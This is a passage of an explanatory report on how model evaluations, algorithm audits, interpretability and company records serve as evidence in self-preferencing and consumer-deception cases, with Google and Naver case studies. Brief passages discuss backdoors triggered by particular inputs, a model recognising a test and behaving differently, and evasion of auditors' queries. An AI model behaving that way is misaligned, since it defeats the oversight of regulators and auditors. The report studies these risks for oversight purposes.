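# Interpretability and model evaluations as evidence in competition and consumer protection cases

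## What has to be proved, and what counts as evidence about a model

Competition law bars powerful companies from shutting out rivals, and consumer protection law bars companies of any size from misleading buyers or treating them unfairly. The authorities that enforce these laws include the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). As companies place AI models between buyers and sellers, authorities increasingly have to establish facts about how a model behaves. The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) describes two of the main concerns, which are that platforms may exclude competitors by favoring their own products (self-preferencing) and that systems may manipulate consumers' choices without their awareness. Most enforcement cases about algorithms so far have involved self-preferencing, according to the Organisation for Economic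 Co-operation and Development (OECD) in *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note for competition officials.

Evidence about a model can come from tests of its behaviour, audits of the service built on it, research methods that explain its outputs (interpretability), or the company's own files. How useful that evidence is in a case depends on what the authority has to prove, which varies by legal claim.

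To distinguish the claims, suppose a large retailer runs an online marketplace where other merchants sell alongside the retailer's own brand. It offers shoppers an assistant built on a language model and advertises it as finding "the best product for you". When a shopper asks for a kettle under €40, the assistant recommends the retailer's own, although a rival's costs less and has better reviews. It does much the same with toasters and towels. The shopper can't tell from the recommendations what caused them. Someone at the retailer may have written an instruction to favour its own brand. Or the retailer may have trained the model on past sales, which its own brand dominated, and nobody wanted or noticed the result. Or the assistant may give weight to fast delivery, and the retailer's goods happen to ship from nearer warehouses.

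### Claims under consumer law

Section 5 of the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018), prohibits unfair methods of competition and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The statute does not define deception, but the FTC (1983) set out three elements in a letter to a congressional committee chairman. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of the group the seller is targeting, such as children. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually deceived, and it treats a finding of materiality as a finding that injury is likely.

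Proof of intent makes the elements easier to establish, though intent is not itself an element. If a seller intended to convey an implied claim, the FTC presumes that consumers who understood it that way were reasonable, and infers that the claim was material. It also presumes materiality if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the omitted information. If a message from the retailer's product team shows such intent or knowledge, the FTC may not need a consumer survey.

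The retailer's slogan is an express claim, though its lawyers would call it puffery, an obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Without the slogan, the FTC would need an implied claim. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on which it took comments until 31 July, would supply one. The FTC's main argument is that AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, so consumers reasonably expect no hidden objectives. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) concentrated on undisclosed ideological objectives, but the reasoning seems to extend to commercial ones. Companies could avoid deception in the same way for both. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering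 of AI products and services*, they could disclose, repeatedly and conspicuously, that their systems put certain objectives ahead of users' requests.

Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that this theory of implied representation departs from the 1983 statement. He approves, however, of a footnote that separates steering by design from hallucinations, the false outputs that result from the technology's limits. An authority applying the ordinary test need only show what the model's output was and how people would understand it. The proposal would also require some explanation of why the output was distorted, which would be much harder to give for the assistant trained on past sales than for the one with a written instruction.

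Unfairness is a separate claim, and it doesn't require a false statement. In 1994 Congress wrote the test into Section 5, closely following an earlier FTC policy statement. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The claim doesn't require intent, but it does require a causal link between the practice and the actual or likely injury. This makes unfairness the natural US claim against manipulation, meaning influencing a choice by impairing a person's ability to decide. The kettle example is a weaker unfairness case. Overpaying by a few euros can amount to substantial injury across millions of purchases, but the retailer would argue that shoppers could have avoided it by scrolling down.

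The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers similar conduct. Its general clause applies to a practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. More specific rules cover misleading statements and omissions that are likely to lead the average consumer to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Others cover aggressive practices, including undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. An authority can obtain an order without proving actual loss, intention or negligence. One provision that closely fits the assistant requires a service that lets consumers search among different traders' products to disclose the main parameters that determine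 the ranking, and their relative importance. If ownership is one of those parameters and the retailer has not disclosed it, the omission is itself the basis for a case. UK law grew out of the same directive, and the CMA describes a similar general duty there, alongside bans on misleading and aggressive practices.

### Claims under competition law

To prove monopolisation under Section 2 of the US Sherman Act, a plaintiff must show that a company holds monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it through exclusionary conduct, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. The conduct must harm the competitive process, so a rival's lost sales are not enough. An authority seeking an injunction need not reconstruct the market as it would have been without the conduct. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court found it enough that the conduct reasonably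 appeared capable of contributing significantly to the survival of a monopoly. Evidence of intent mainly helps judges predict effects. Attempted monopolisation, by contrast, requires a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. Section 2 does not generally ban self-preferencing, and a retailer with a modest market share could tilt its assistant towards its own products without violating it.

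Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. The EU's Court of Justice treats abuse as an objective concept, so the Commission need not prove intent, although it may rely on intent as one circumstance among others. The Commission must show that the conduct departs from competition on the merits and is capable of restricting competition in actual market conditions, but it need not show that rivals have already left the market. The company may argue that its conduct was objectively justified, for example by a real gain in quality. Here too, favouring one's own products is not automatically unlawful.

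The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) removes most of these steps for gatekeepers, a small group of large platforms that the Commission has designated, but only for the services named in the designation. Article 6(5) prohibits a gatekeeper from treating its own products or services more favourably than a third party's similar ones in ranking and related indexing and crawling. It also requires the gatekeeper to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. The article does not require proof of intent, a market definition, or actual or likely harm, and the Act obliges the gatekeeper to demonstrate its own compliance. The Act's definition of ranking covers virtual assistants and cases where the user receives only one result, as often happens with a conversational assistant.

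The parties can still dispute which products are similar, and whether a difference in position is favourable treatment or the genuine result of a neutral criterion. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced a €460 million fine for self-preferencing on Google Search. This comparison took up much space in the decision. According to *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, from the trade publication PPC Land, the decision runs to 153 pages and covers nine Google services, including a solitaire game. If the Commission had designated the retailer's marketplace and its assistant, a written instruction to favour the house brand would be a plain breach. Learned favouritism would probably be one too, since the article has no exception for accidents. The delivery-speed version would depend on whether the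 criterion was fair.

### The kinds of evidence

In a behavioural evaluation, an evaluator gives a model chosen inputs and scores its outputs. To test the assistant, an evaluator could present the same kettle listing many times, first with the retailer named as seller and then with a rival named instead. If the assistant recommends the kettle in 70 of 100 runs under the retailer's name and in 40 of 100 under the rival's, the retailer's name raises the rate by 30 percentage points, with some uncertainty because a model's answers vary from run to run. Because nothing else changed, this is evidence of cause, but only for the effect of the seller's name. If the assistant favours something associated with the retailer's own goods, such as the warehouse they ship from, the test could show no effect even though the assistant still favours those goods. The result also holds only for the version tested,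 and a model accessed through a developer interface may lack the instructions, product data and personal history that the public service adds.

Algorithm audits deal with that problem by examining the deployed system to answer a stated question. The term is loose, and the DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, uses it for everything from checking governance documents to testing outputs and inspecting a system's inner workings. The paper also points out that regulators need to look at the whole process around an algorithm, including any human review. For the assistant, that process would include whatever software draws up the shortlist, because even a neutral language model can only choose from the options it receives.

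*A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) compares the ways an auditor can collect data without the company's help. Scraping, which automatically collects what a site displays, works at scale but usually misses how the system responds to users. Sock puppets, which are fake accounts programmed to act like particular kinds of shopper, come closer to an experiment, but they imitate shoppers less well as the interaction gets longer. Real users can donate data through a browser extension. Their experience is genuine, but they differ in too many unobserved ways to support firm conclusions about cause, and those who volunteer may not be representative. Surveys record what users experienced and believed, but cannot establish how the algorithm works. This matters less in a deception case, where the authority has to prove what consumers believed as part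 of its case.

Interpretability methods take two main forms. In the first, researchers remove or alter parts of a prompt or a listing and measure how much the output changes. In the second, they examine the model's internal computations. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to detect from the activations whether the retailer owns a listing. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers delete or replace the relevant activations, run the model again and check whether the recommendation changes. Repeating this across many components may isolate a circuit, the subset of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour. In the kettle case, this might distinguish a preference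 for the retailer's own listings from a preference for quick delivery. It would be much weaker evidence of what anyone at the retailer wanted, since training on old sales figures and training on deliberately slanted examples could leave similar traces.

Authorities need company documents to prove motive. These include design papers, staff messages, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, and the results of experiments in which the retailer showed different versions of the assistant to different shoppers. They also include logs of conversations and purchases, which are often the best evidence of effect because they record what people bought. Documents are less reliable as evidence of how a trained model works. The CMA accepts that developers may not fully anticipate how machine-learning systems will behave, but still holds firms responsible for overseeing them.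 In the version of the example where the model learned its preference from sales data, the files might contain nothing about favouritism.

### From outside to inside access

An auditor with the least access can only observe the outputs shown to users. An auditor who can also send inputs can run controlled tests. Both are forms of outside access, often called black-box access. Inside access, or white-box access, means being able to examine the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), activations, training data, code or internal records. A company might grant only part of this access, such as its logs but not the weights. Methods that weigh the influence of inputs often work from outside, while probes and circuit analysis require access to the model itself.

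There is broad agreement in the published guidance that inside access helps investigators establish more than they could from outside. The CMA considers that authorities can spot potentially problematic systems from outside, but need proper audit methods to understand fully how a system works and whether it breaks the law. Harpenau and colleagues conclude that outside audits can be meaningful, but that support from the platform makes precise and causal findings much more feasible. The OECD says the most effective techniques often require both the algorithm and its input and output data. All three were mainly considering ranking, recommendation and pricing systems, where an investigator with the code may be able to find a rule that promotes the owner's goods. A language model's weights contain no such readable rule. The OECD also warns that deep learning, the technique behind language models,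 makes it difficult to know which features a system relied on. Inside access to the retailer's assistant would therefore be most useful, at least at first, for examining the instructions, shortlisting code and logs that surround the model.

The table shows how the four kinds of evidence relate to the main legal elements. It does not cover whether a court would admit a given item, whether the authority could compel access to it, or who bears the burden of proof.

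| What the authority may have to prove | Where it matters | Behavioural evaluation | Algorithm audit | Interpretability finding | Company documents and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim, or an omission | Deception; EU misleading practices | Records what the model tells users | Records adverts and disclosures as users see them | Little use | Strong |
| What consumers would understand | Deception; EU misleading practices | Little use alone | Useful if it includes a survey | None | Indirect, through the company's user research |
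| Likely effect on consumers' choices | Deception; all EU unfair-practice rules | Only with human participants | Partial | None | Strong, from experiments and purchase logs |
| Substantial consumer injury, actual or likely | FTC unfairness | Little use alone | Partial | None | Strong, from purchases and complaints |
| Better treatment of the owner's products | DMA Article 6(5); self-preferencing cases under Article 102 or Section 2 | Strong for the version tested | Strong for the service as deployed | Supporting | Strong, from ranking rules and output logs |
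| Why the system produces that treatment | The FTC's 2026 proposal; company defences | Shows the effect of a changed input | Partial; better with company help | Potentially strong, if interventions confirm it | Strong for written rules, weak for learned behaviour |
| Monopoly power or dominance | Monopolisation; Article 102 | None | None | None | Partial; needs market data from others |
| Harm to competition, actual or likely | Monopolisation; Article 102 | Little use alone | Shows rivals' lost visibility | None | Strong when joined to market data |
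| Intent | Required for attempted monopolisation; helpful elsewhere | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |

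## Four positions on how far this evidence can carry a case

Writers on this evidence disagree about how much of it an authority needs and who should produce it. Some think testing a product from outside is enough. Others think authorities must also examine the model and the records behind it. A third group doubts that present methods can support a finding of infringement, and a fourth would make the company prove that its system complies. Many of these writers were writing about search rankings, hiring software or DNA analysis, so applying their arguments to a shopping assistant takes some inference.

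### Outside testing is enough

The main argument for relying on outside tests is that much of the law, including Article 6(5) of the DMA, concerns what a product does rather than how it works. An authority that insists on explaining the model therefore takes on a harder task than the law requires. Outside tests also don't depend on the company's consent, and a company that disputes the result can repeat them.

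Independent auditors add that online markets are easy to watch. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), by a team of computer scientists and lawyers, examined Amazon without the company's help. The team collected more than 100,000 related-item recommendations from the pages of 5,352 products in the battery category, 17 of them Amazon's own brands. On average, an Amazon product appeared 46 times among the ordinary recommendations and 520 times among the sponsored ones, compared with 11 and 9 times for other sellers' products. The team also put 1,000 shopping queries to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which adds a single product to the shopper's cart, and compared its choices with the top results on Amazon's website. Asked to judge ten pairs each, 100 people chose the website's product over Alexa's in 73% of the comparisons.

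The team says the Alexa result would suggest self-preferencing only if Alexa's choices came from sellers tied to Amazon. They add that such studies cannot replace legal analysis, and that an outsider will often struggle to tell a design that favours the platform from one that gives shoppers what they want.

Economists have tried to solve that last problem. A simple test compares the platform's products with others that have the same price, reviews and delivery time, and treats any remaining difference in ranking as favouritism. But shoppers may like the house kettle for reasons the data don't record. *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) describes an alternative that several economists prefer, in which a ranking is judged by its results. Suppose that recommending the retailer's kettle leads to a purchase in 8 of 100 conversations, and recommending the rival's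 would lead to a purchase in 12. An assistant that served shoppers' preferences would recommend the rival's. If it keeps recommending the retailer's, the test counts the excess as favouritism. Haupt's own version allows ownership to influence the ranking only through a sound prediction of what shoppers will choose, and he applies the same rule to AI shopping agents.

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) covers both kinds of test, applies them to Amazon using data from commercial tracking firms, and suggests that an analyst could use a web crawler instead. However, the figure of 12 in 100 describes something that did not happen. Haupt says that valid estimates usually need randomised rankings, or an outside event that changed them. Normally only the company can randomise rankings on a live service, so the best outside test may need the company's help.

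Outside tests can also find stable preferences in language models. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each put Tesla among their top five recommendations in about nine of ten answers about electric cars, across different user groups and wordings. None of the three developers makes Teslas, and the models may name the brand often simply because it is famous. The same method would provide stronger evidence in a case if the favoured brand belonged to the model's owner and comparable brands were recommended less often.

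Some experimental evidence supports doing without access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that extra queries help an auditor more than inside access when measuring the average difference in how a model treats two groups. Their explanation is that this difference is an average over the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. They used small classifiers, but the same reasoning should apply to how often an assistant recommends its owner's goods. Outsiders may even have an advantage in some respects. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers and users often observe behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test.

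### Authorities need to look inside

Outside results leave the company free to offer its own explanation. If a test shows that the assistant favours the retailer's kettle, the retailer can attribute this to fast delivery. If an evaluator then varies the delivery time, the retailer can give another reason. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) calls this model multiplicity: many explanations fit the same outputs, but only some would make the company liable.

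They don't think a company's description of its system solves the problem either. Their best example comes from criminal trials, where prosecutors relied on two DNA analysis programs, FST and TrueAllele, that used the same general method. An audit of FST's source code found that it left out some weakly informative genetic markers. Nobody could have learned of this omission from the documentation, and it overstated the likelihood of guilt. The discovery helped a defendant persuade a New Jersey court to grant access to TrueAllele's code, but courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele disputes that Cen and colleagues surveyed. The example is a good argument for reading the assistant's shortlisting code, but a weaker one for examining the language model's weights.

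Interpretability researchers argue for going that far. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, write that "Standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain their origins". They also ask whether testing outputs alone can rule out backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. The assistant might favour the house brand only when a shopper mentions a gift. An evaluator who never mentioned a gift would miss this, but someone studying the model's internals might notice it without guessing the trigger.

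A company might also cheat by answering an auditor's query with the model's real response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues simulated this and found that their detector did no better than chance when it used only the reported predictions, but improved once it could see the model's internal values. A determined company could falsify those values too, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder because many layers would have to agree.

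Supporters of this position acknowledge that the methods are still limited. Orgad and colleagues say that much interpretability research uses small models and simplified tasks, and often lacks rigorous comparison with other approaches. They add that most methods need access to a model's weights, which the developers of the most powerful models often withhold. Another review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), finds it uncertain how technical progress in studying models' internal computations will lead to better governance.

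### Present methods are too unstable to support a finding

Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity* that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." He studied circuits in one small language model on one task and found that the regulatory statement an analyst would draw from them differed in 73% of pairs of defensible settings. He objects to filing such a finding as if a second competent analyst would confirm it, but does not conclude that interpretability is worthless. In litigation, the company's expert might be able to counter the authority's analysis without finding a mistake in it, by choosing other reasonable settings and presenting a different circuit.

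Other methods have related problems. An auditor who cannot query a recommendation system may train a surrogate model to imitate it and then explain the surrogate. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, show that a company can contest such an explanation by using a different surrogate. They propose working directly from observed inputs and outputs to find which features best predict the system's decisions. This removes the surrogate, but a feature can predict decisions without causing them. For example, the seller's name might predict recommendations only because the retailer's goods arrive sooner. Probes can also perform worse on cases unlike those they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies told by language models. With the most data and access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds, where 0.5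 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Industry objections focus more on what a model's outputs can prove. ACT, the trade group for smaller software firms, responded to the FTC's proposed policy statement in *Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026). It points out that outputs vary with prompts, context and settings, and argues that, as a result, "An isolated response may not establish the objectives of a system". ACT wants the FTC to produce concrete evidence of the company's claims, the design choice at issue, the resulting outputs and the effect on consumers. Well-designed outside testing would meet part of this demand, because it can draw on a hundred controlled runs instead of a single response. Evidence of the design choice would usually have to come from the company. ACT accepts that secretly making a product less accurate for commercial ends may be unlawful.

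Google (2025), responding to the European Commission's first review of the DMA, argued that "specific outcomes should not be the benchmark against which such compliance is assessed". For example, it says the screen on which users choose a browser may comply even if most of them keep the one they had. This is a reasonable point about market outcomes, but it doesn't really apply to a test that compares how a platform ranks its own service and a rival's. Google's complaints about procedure are more relevant. It says that the Commission's demands often rest on "unverified and abstract feedback", and that its lawyers can see the Commission's file only for a short time in a data room. A company could make much the same complaints about a behavioural evaluation if the authority withheld its prompts, its scoring rules or the runs in which it found nothing.

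None of these critics quite says that tests should only generate leads or back up documents, but that position follows naturally from their objections. A lead only has to justify asking for more information, so a shaky result may be good enough. A shaky result also becomes more believable if a product manager's message supports the same conclusion. The approach works badly when there is no such message, as may happen if the assistant learned its preference from old sales data.

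### The company should have to prove that its system complies

Putting the burden on the retailer would give the job to the party best able to do it, because the retailer has the model, the logs and the engineers who built the assistant, and can run experiments on its own shoppers. Otherwise, a company can demand that its opponent justify a request for access while itself holding the information that would justify it. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". They studied courtroom disputes, mostly involving private parties and criminal defendants. An authority with investigative powers is in a better position, though it may still need to know what to ask for.

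The DMA reflects much of this reasoning. It requires gatekeepers to demonstrate compliance, and it presumes that a company above certain thresholds is a gatekeeper unless the company rebuts the presumption.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues from the perspective of people affected by algorithms that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot check it. He surveyed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the disputes that had ended, complainants with some access to evidence won 101 of 109, while those without access won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly account for the association. The way he coded access may also strengthen it, because in borderline cases he counted complainants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, and such people probably had better cases anyway.

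His remedy does not go as far as reversing the burden of proof. He would give people a legal right to test a model from outside by submitting changed inputs and seeing whether the decision changes, without any disclosure of the model's internals. This fits his survey finding that complainants with only partial access, which could mean little more than seeing outputs, won 56 of 58 resolved cases.

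Haupt combines outside testing with a duty on the company in a more demanding way. He proposes a protocol that a platform could follow to show that it does not favour itself:

1. The platform screens the features in its ranking rule for stand-ins for ownership, such as whether it ships the product itself. A feature too closely tied to ownership may help to predict what shoppers want, but may not enter the ranking rule directly.
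2. It randomises the ranking for a small share of traffic, perhaps 0.01%, to estimate how often shoppers would choose each product in each position. Where it can't randomise, it may use other methods of estimating cause.
3. It tests whether the ranking rule it has declared accounts for the rankings that shoppers actually saw.

The protocol also requires logs of the products considered for each request and what the shopper did. One weakness is that it starts by assuming the platform does not favour itself, and the platform passes unless the data contradict this. Small samples make contradiction less likely, so a company could benefit from testing badly. To prevent that, the authority would have to decide in advance how small a bias the test must be able to detect.

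A duty to demonstrate compliance is also hard to meet when the company and the regulator disagree about what compliance means. Google says it has made more than 40 submissions on ways to comply with Article 6(5), and that it and the Commission still disagree about how its search results should look. Even if the burden rests with the company, someone else has to be able to test its evidence. In the New Jersey case, the court observed that TrueAllele's own developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting the program.

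### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement disappears when the claims are considered separately. Goyal and colleagues found inside access far more useful for catching falsified answers than for measuring a gap between groups, so an authority need not demand the same access in every case. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often replace another. For example, a company that refuses to hand over its training data might instead provide logs and enough computing power for systematic tests. An authority could also combine the positions by first testing from outside, then requesting records where the results look suspicious, and finally asking the company to justify what the records show. Five questions remain in dispute.

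- What does the law require the authority to prove? Outside tests go furthest where unequal treatment is itself the infringement, as under the DMA. In abuse of dominance cases "there are no presumptions", as the consultancy Copenhagen Economics notes in *Playing favourites*, so even a perfect measurement of the assistant's bias would not be enough.

- Does the measurement capture the legal wrong? According to *Self-Preferencing Practices and Their Future After the DMA*, the main difficulty in applying Article 6(5) is to separate ranking features that serve users from bias that harms them. Dash and colleagues doubt that a neutral marketplace always exists for comparison, partly because a platform's design shapes what its shoppers come to prefer.

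- Do findings inside a model show cause? Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what circuit methods now produce. A judge would want to know whether the assistant recommended the kettle because the retailer owned it, and perhaps whether anyone intended that.

- Do the results repeat? Answers vary between runs, and circuits vary with the analyst's settings. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Or the company may update or withdraw the model before anyone can examine the version that shoppers used.

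- Who can get access? *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats the external regulator as the typical investigator with nothing but inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, who needs the model holder's cooperation to go any deeper. If an authority can neither obtain that cooperation nor compel it, better interpretability methods will mostly help the company.

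## What competition cases about algorithms have rested on

The main competition cases about algorithms so far concern search results, online marketplaces and taxi dispatch. None concerns a language model, but they show how much technical evidence authorities have needed. Authorities won some of these cases largely by describing what users could see on a page, and lost others in court despite knowing in detail how the company had changed its algorithm.

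### Google Shopping

In June 2017 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in search by favouring its own comparison-shopping service, which gathers offers from many online shops. *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus*, an academic commentary on the case, describes the abuse as a combination of two practices. Google displayed its own shopping results prominently at the top of the page and applied adjustment algorithms, such as Panda, that pushed rival comparison sites down the ordinary results.

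Anyone who searched for a product could see the promotion. To show the demotion, the Commission collected 5.2 terabytes of real search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries, and reported that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page.

Connecting a position on the page with harm to competition was harder. The Commission started with click data, surveys and eye-tracking studies, which indicated that the ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the top result on the second page about 1%. These figures alone don't prove that position matters, because a search engine tries to put the most relevant results first and people might have chosen those anyway. The Commission therefore also relied on evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. This was the closest the case came to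 a controlled test, but it tested how users behaved rather than how Google's algorithm did.

The Commission also relied on traffic data. After particular demotions, visits to some rival sites suddenly fell, by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany, and the Commission said other factors could not explain the drops. Traffic to Google's own shopping service rose 45-fold in the UK over the period of the abuse. In an internal paper from 2006, Google had conceded that its first shopping service did not work, which made it less likely that the later growth came from quality alone.

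Google disputed the traffic analysis in the EU's General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions. According to a 2021 press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court rejected Google's arguments because they covered only the effect of displaying Google's own results, not the effect of placing rivals poorly. The Commission had based its finding on the two effects combined, using traffic data and the correlation between a result's visibility and the visits it brought. Similarly, testing a shopping assistant by changing only the seller's name would miss part of the effect if the retailer had also removed rivals from the shortlist.

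*Google Shopping* (Persch, 2021) reports that the General Court upheld the €2.42 billion fine and dismissed Google's challenge almost entirely. The Court annulled only the finding of infringement in 13 national markets for general search, because the Commission had not shown even potential harm to competition there. The evidence about clicks and traffic concerned comparison shopping and did not establish anything about competition between search engines.

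In 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's further appeal. Clifford Chance's *Google Shopping CJEU judgment* (2024), a law firm's briefing, notes that the judgment does not treat favouring as automatically abusive. The Court also confirmed that the Commission must prove a causal link between conduct and effects, but allowed it to use a range of evidence and did not require it to reconstruct in every case what would have happened without the conduct. This helps authorities because rebuilding several years of search traffic under a different ranking would be very difficult without Google's systems.

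Private litigants have used the findings for years. In the UK, Kelkoo, Connexity and other claimants rely on the 2017 decision, which has 755 numbered paragraphs over 243 pages. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025) followed a three-day hearing about which of those paragraphs bind the tribunal and what they mean. PPC Land also reports that a court in Stockholm awarded Klarna Technologies damages for harm to comparison shopping. If an authority writes up technical findings loosely, claimants may therefore have trouble relying on them years later.

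### The 2026 decision on Google Search

In its decision of 23 July 2026, the Commission imposed a €460 million fine for self-preferencing. The decision deals with some of the same features of Google Search but needed much less evidence about the market, because Article 6(5) of the DMA does not require proof of harm.

Most of the evidence on record came from Google's parent, Alphabet, and from Google's results page. Alphabet filed compliance reports in March 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to the European Commission's published decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the Commission also sent four requests for information between May and August 2024, and Alphabet's last reply arrived that September. The two sides met ten times. PPC Land's long account of the decision describes a close examination of page features but mentions no experiment on the ranking algorithm.

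For each service, the Commission asked whether Google offered something distinct from its search engine on or beside the results page, whether other companies offered similar services that also appeared there, and whether Google treated its own more favourably.

It judged whether a unit was distinct mainly by what users could do with it. A unit that lets people filter and compare hotel offers on the results page, with a view to booking, does more than help them find information on websites. A unit could also count as distinct because of where its contents came from. Google's sports results come mainly from data it licenses from a particular group of suppliers, and Google codes the solitaire game itself. A visitor can see a hotel filter, but may need the company's help to learn about licensing arrangements. This approach used only a little inside information and required no access to ranking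 code.

To assess whether Google favoured its own services, the Commission compared how often each service appeared, how much information it showed, whether it had pictures, and what users could do with it. On hotel searches, for example, Google's unit includes a map that users can drag and filter, while competing services have no comparable link to their own maps. In March 2024 Google gave rivals enhanced boxes, but the Commission found that these did not make up for the difference, partly because Google's product unit also offered preview pages and a dedicated tab at the top of the page.

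Alphabet mostly argued about definitions. It said that a modern search engine may return direct answers as well as links, so many of the disputed units were simply search results. It also said that a unit is a separate service only if people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission needed empirical evidence of users' expectations and behaviour to prove this. The Commission agreed that search results can take any format, but it judged a unit's purpose from its functions and tasks, not from surveys. It also refused to define "similar" services as those that users regard as substitutes, a test that would have brought back much of the market analysis that competition law requires.

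Alphabet also objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to rivals, suppliers or users. The Commission replied that it did not need any, and that reduced prominence may in itself disadvantage companies that would otherwise have been more visible. In Google Shopping, the Commission had spent much of its effort on this link between visibility and harm.

This approach disadvantages companies that run good evaluations. Suppose the retailer with the shopping assistant could prove in a large randomised trial that customers were happier when the assistant recommended the house brand. On the Commission's reading of Article 6(5), the trial would be largely irrelevant once the authority had shown that the assistant favoured the house brand over a similar product. It would help the retailer more to show that the assistant applied the same fair criteria to everyone.

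Google's own product tests did not help it either, because the decision covered only the measures that Google had put into force, which had not changed since March 2024. Google had proposed and begun testing changes for free shopping, hotel and flight services, and the Commission's press notice on the day of the decision called them substantial progress. The Commission also cited a June 2024 submission in which Google suggested addressing concerns by removing designs that people perceived as benefiting a separate Google service. It relied on this submission, the wording of the law and repeated discussions in finding that Alphabet "could not have been unaware" of the breach.

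The finding did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results, or AI Mode, its conversational search. PPC Land reports that the Commission is still discussing how its principles apply to them, and suggests that the reasoning could serve as a template for an AI case. That seems right for the legal test, but the evidence would be harder to gather. A hotel unit looks much the same to everyone who searches for a hotel, so a few annotated pages can show how prominent it is. Conversational answers vary too much for that, and the authority would have to sample many of them to describe how the service usually behaves. A legal question also has to be settled first, which is whether such summaries are a separate product under Article 6(5) or simply part of a search engine. A court in Frankfurt has read the idea of a separate product narrowly but acknowledged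 that the question remains open.

Google was considering an appeal against this decision in the summer, but none appears to have been reported as of early December 2026. Its September appeals concern two other orders. According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, one requires Google to open Android to other providers of AI software, and the other requires it to share search data with rival search engines. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) also covers the appeal against the search-data order. No court has therefore ruled yet on whether the Commission needed evidence from users in the self-preferencing case.

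### South Korea: Naver, Kakao Mobility and Coupang

South Korea's cases are a better test of whether evidence about an algorithm survives review. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) brought three large cases under general competition and fair-trading law, so it had to prove more than favourable treatment. All three companies went to court.

Naver runs a search engine, a comparison-shopping service and a marketplace for independent sellers. The KFTC fined it 26.6 billion won for changing its shopping search algorithm between 2012 and 2020 to favour sellers on its own marketplace. In a document published by the OECD, Korea said that Naver had manipulated the algorithm secretly and that this had significantly increased its share of the marketplace business. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine*, Naver did not deny revising the algorithm, but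 said in 2020 that the revisions were meant to give users better results. It also said it had improved the algorithm more than 50 times to keep results diverse and give small businesses exposure.

The Seoul High Court upheld the fine in December 2022, but the Supreme Court overturned that judgment in October 2025 and sent the case back. The most detailed account in English is IFLR's *Naver Shopping Prevails in Supreme Court Appeal Regarding Alleged Search Algorithm Self-Preferencing*, by Kim & Chang, the law firm which represented Naver. The article presents the ruling as a triumph, but the reversal is not in doubt, and the article gives specific reasons for it.

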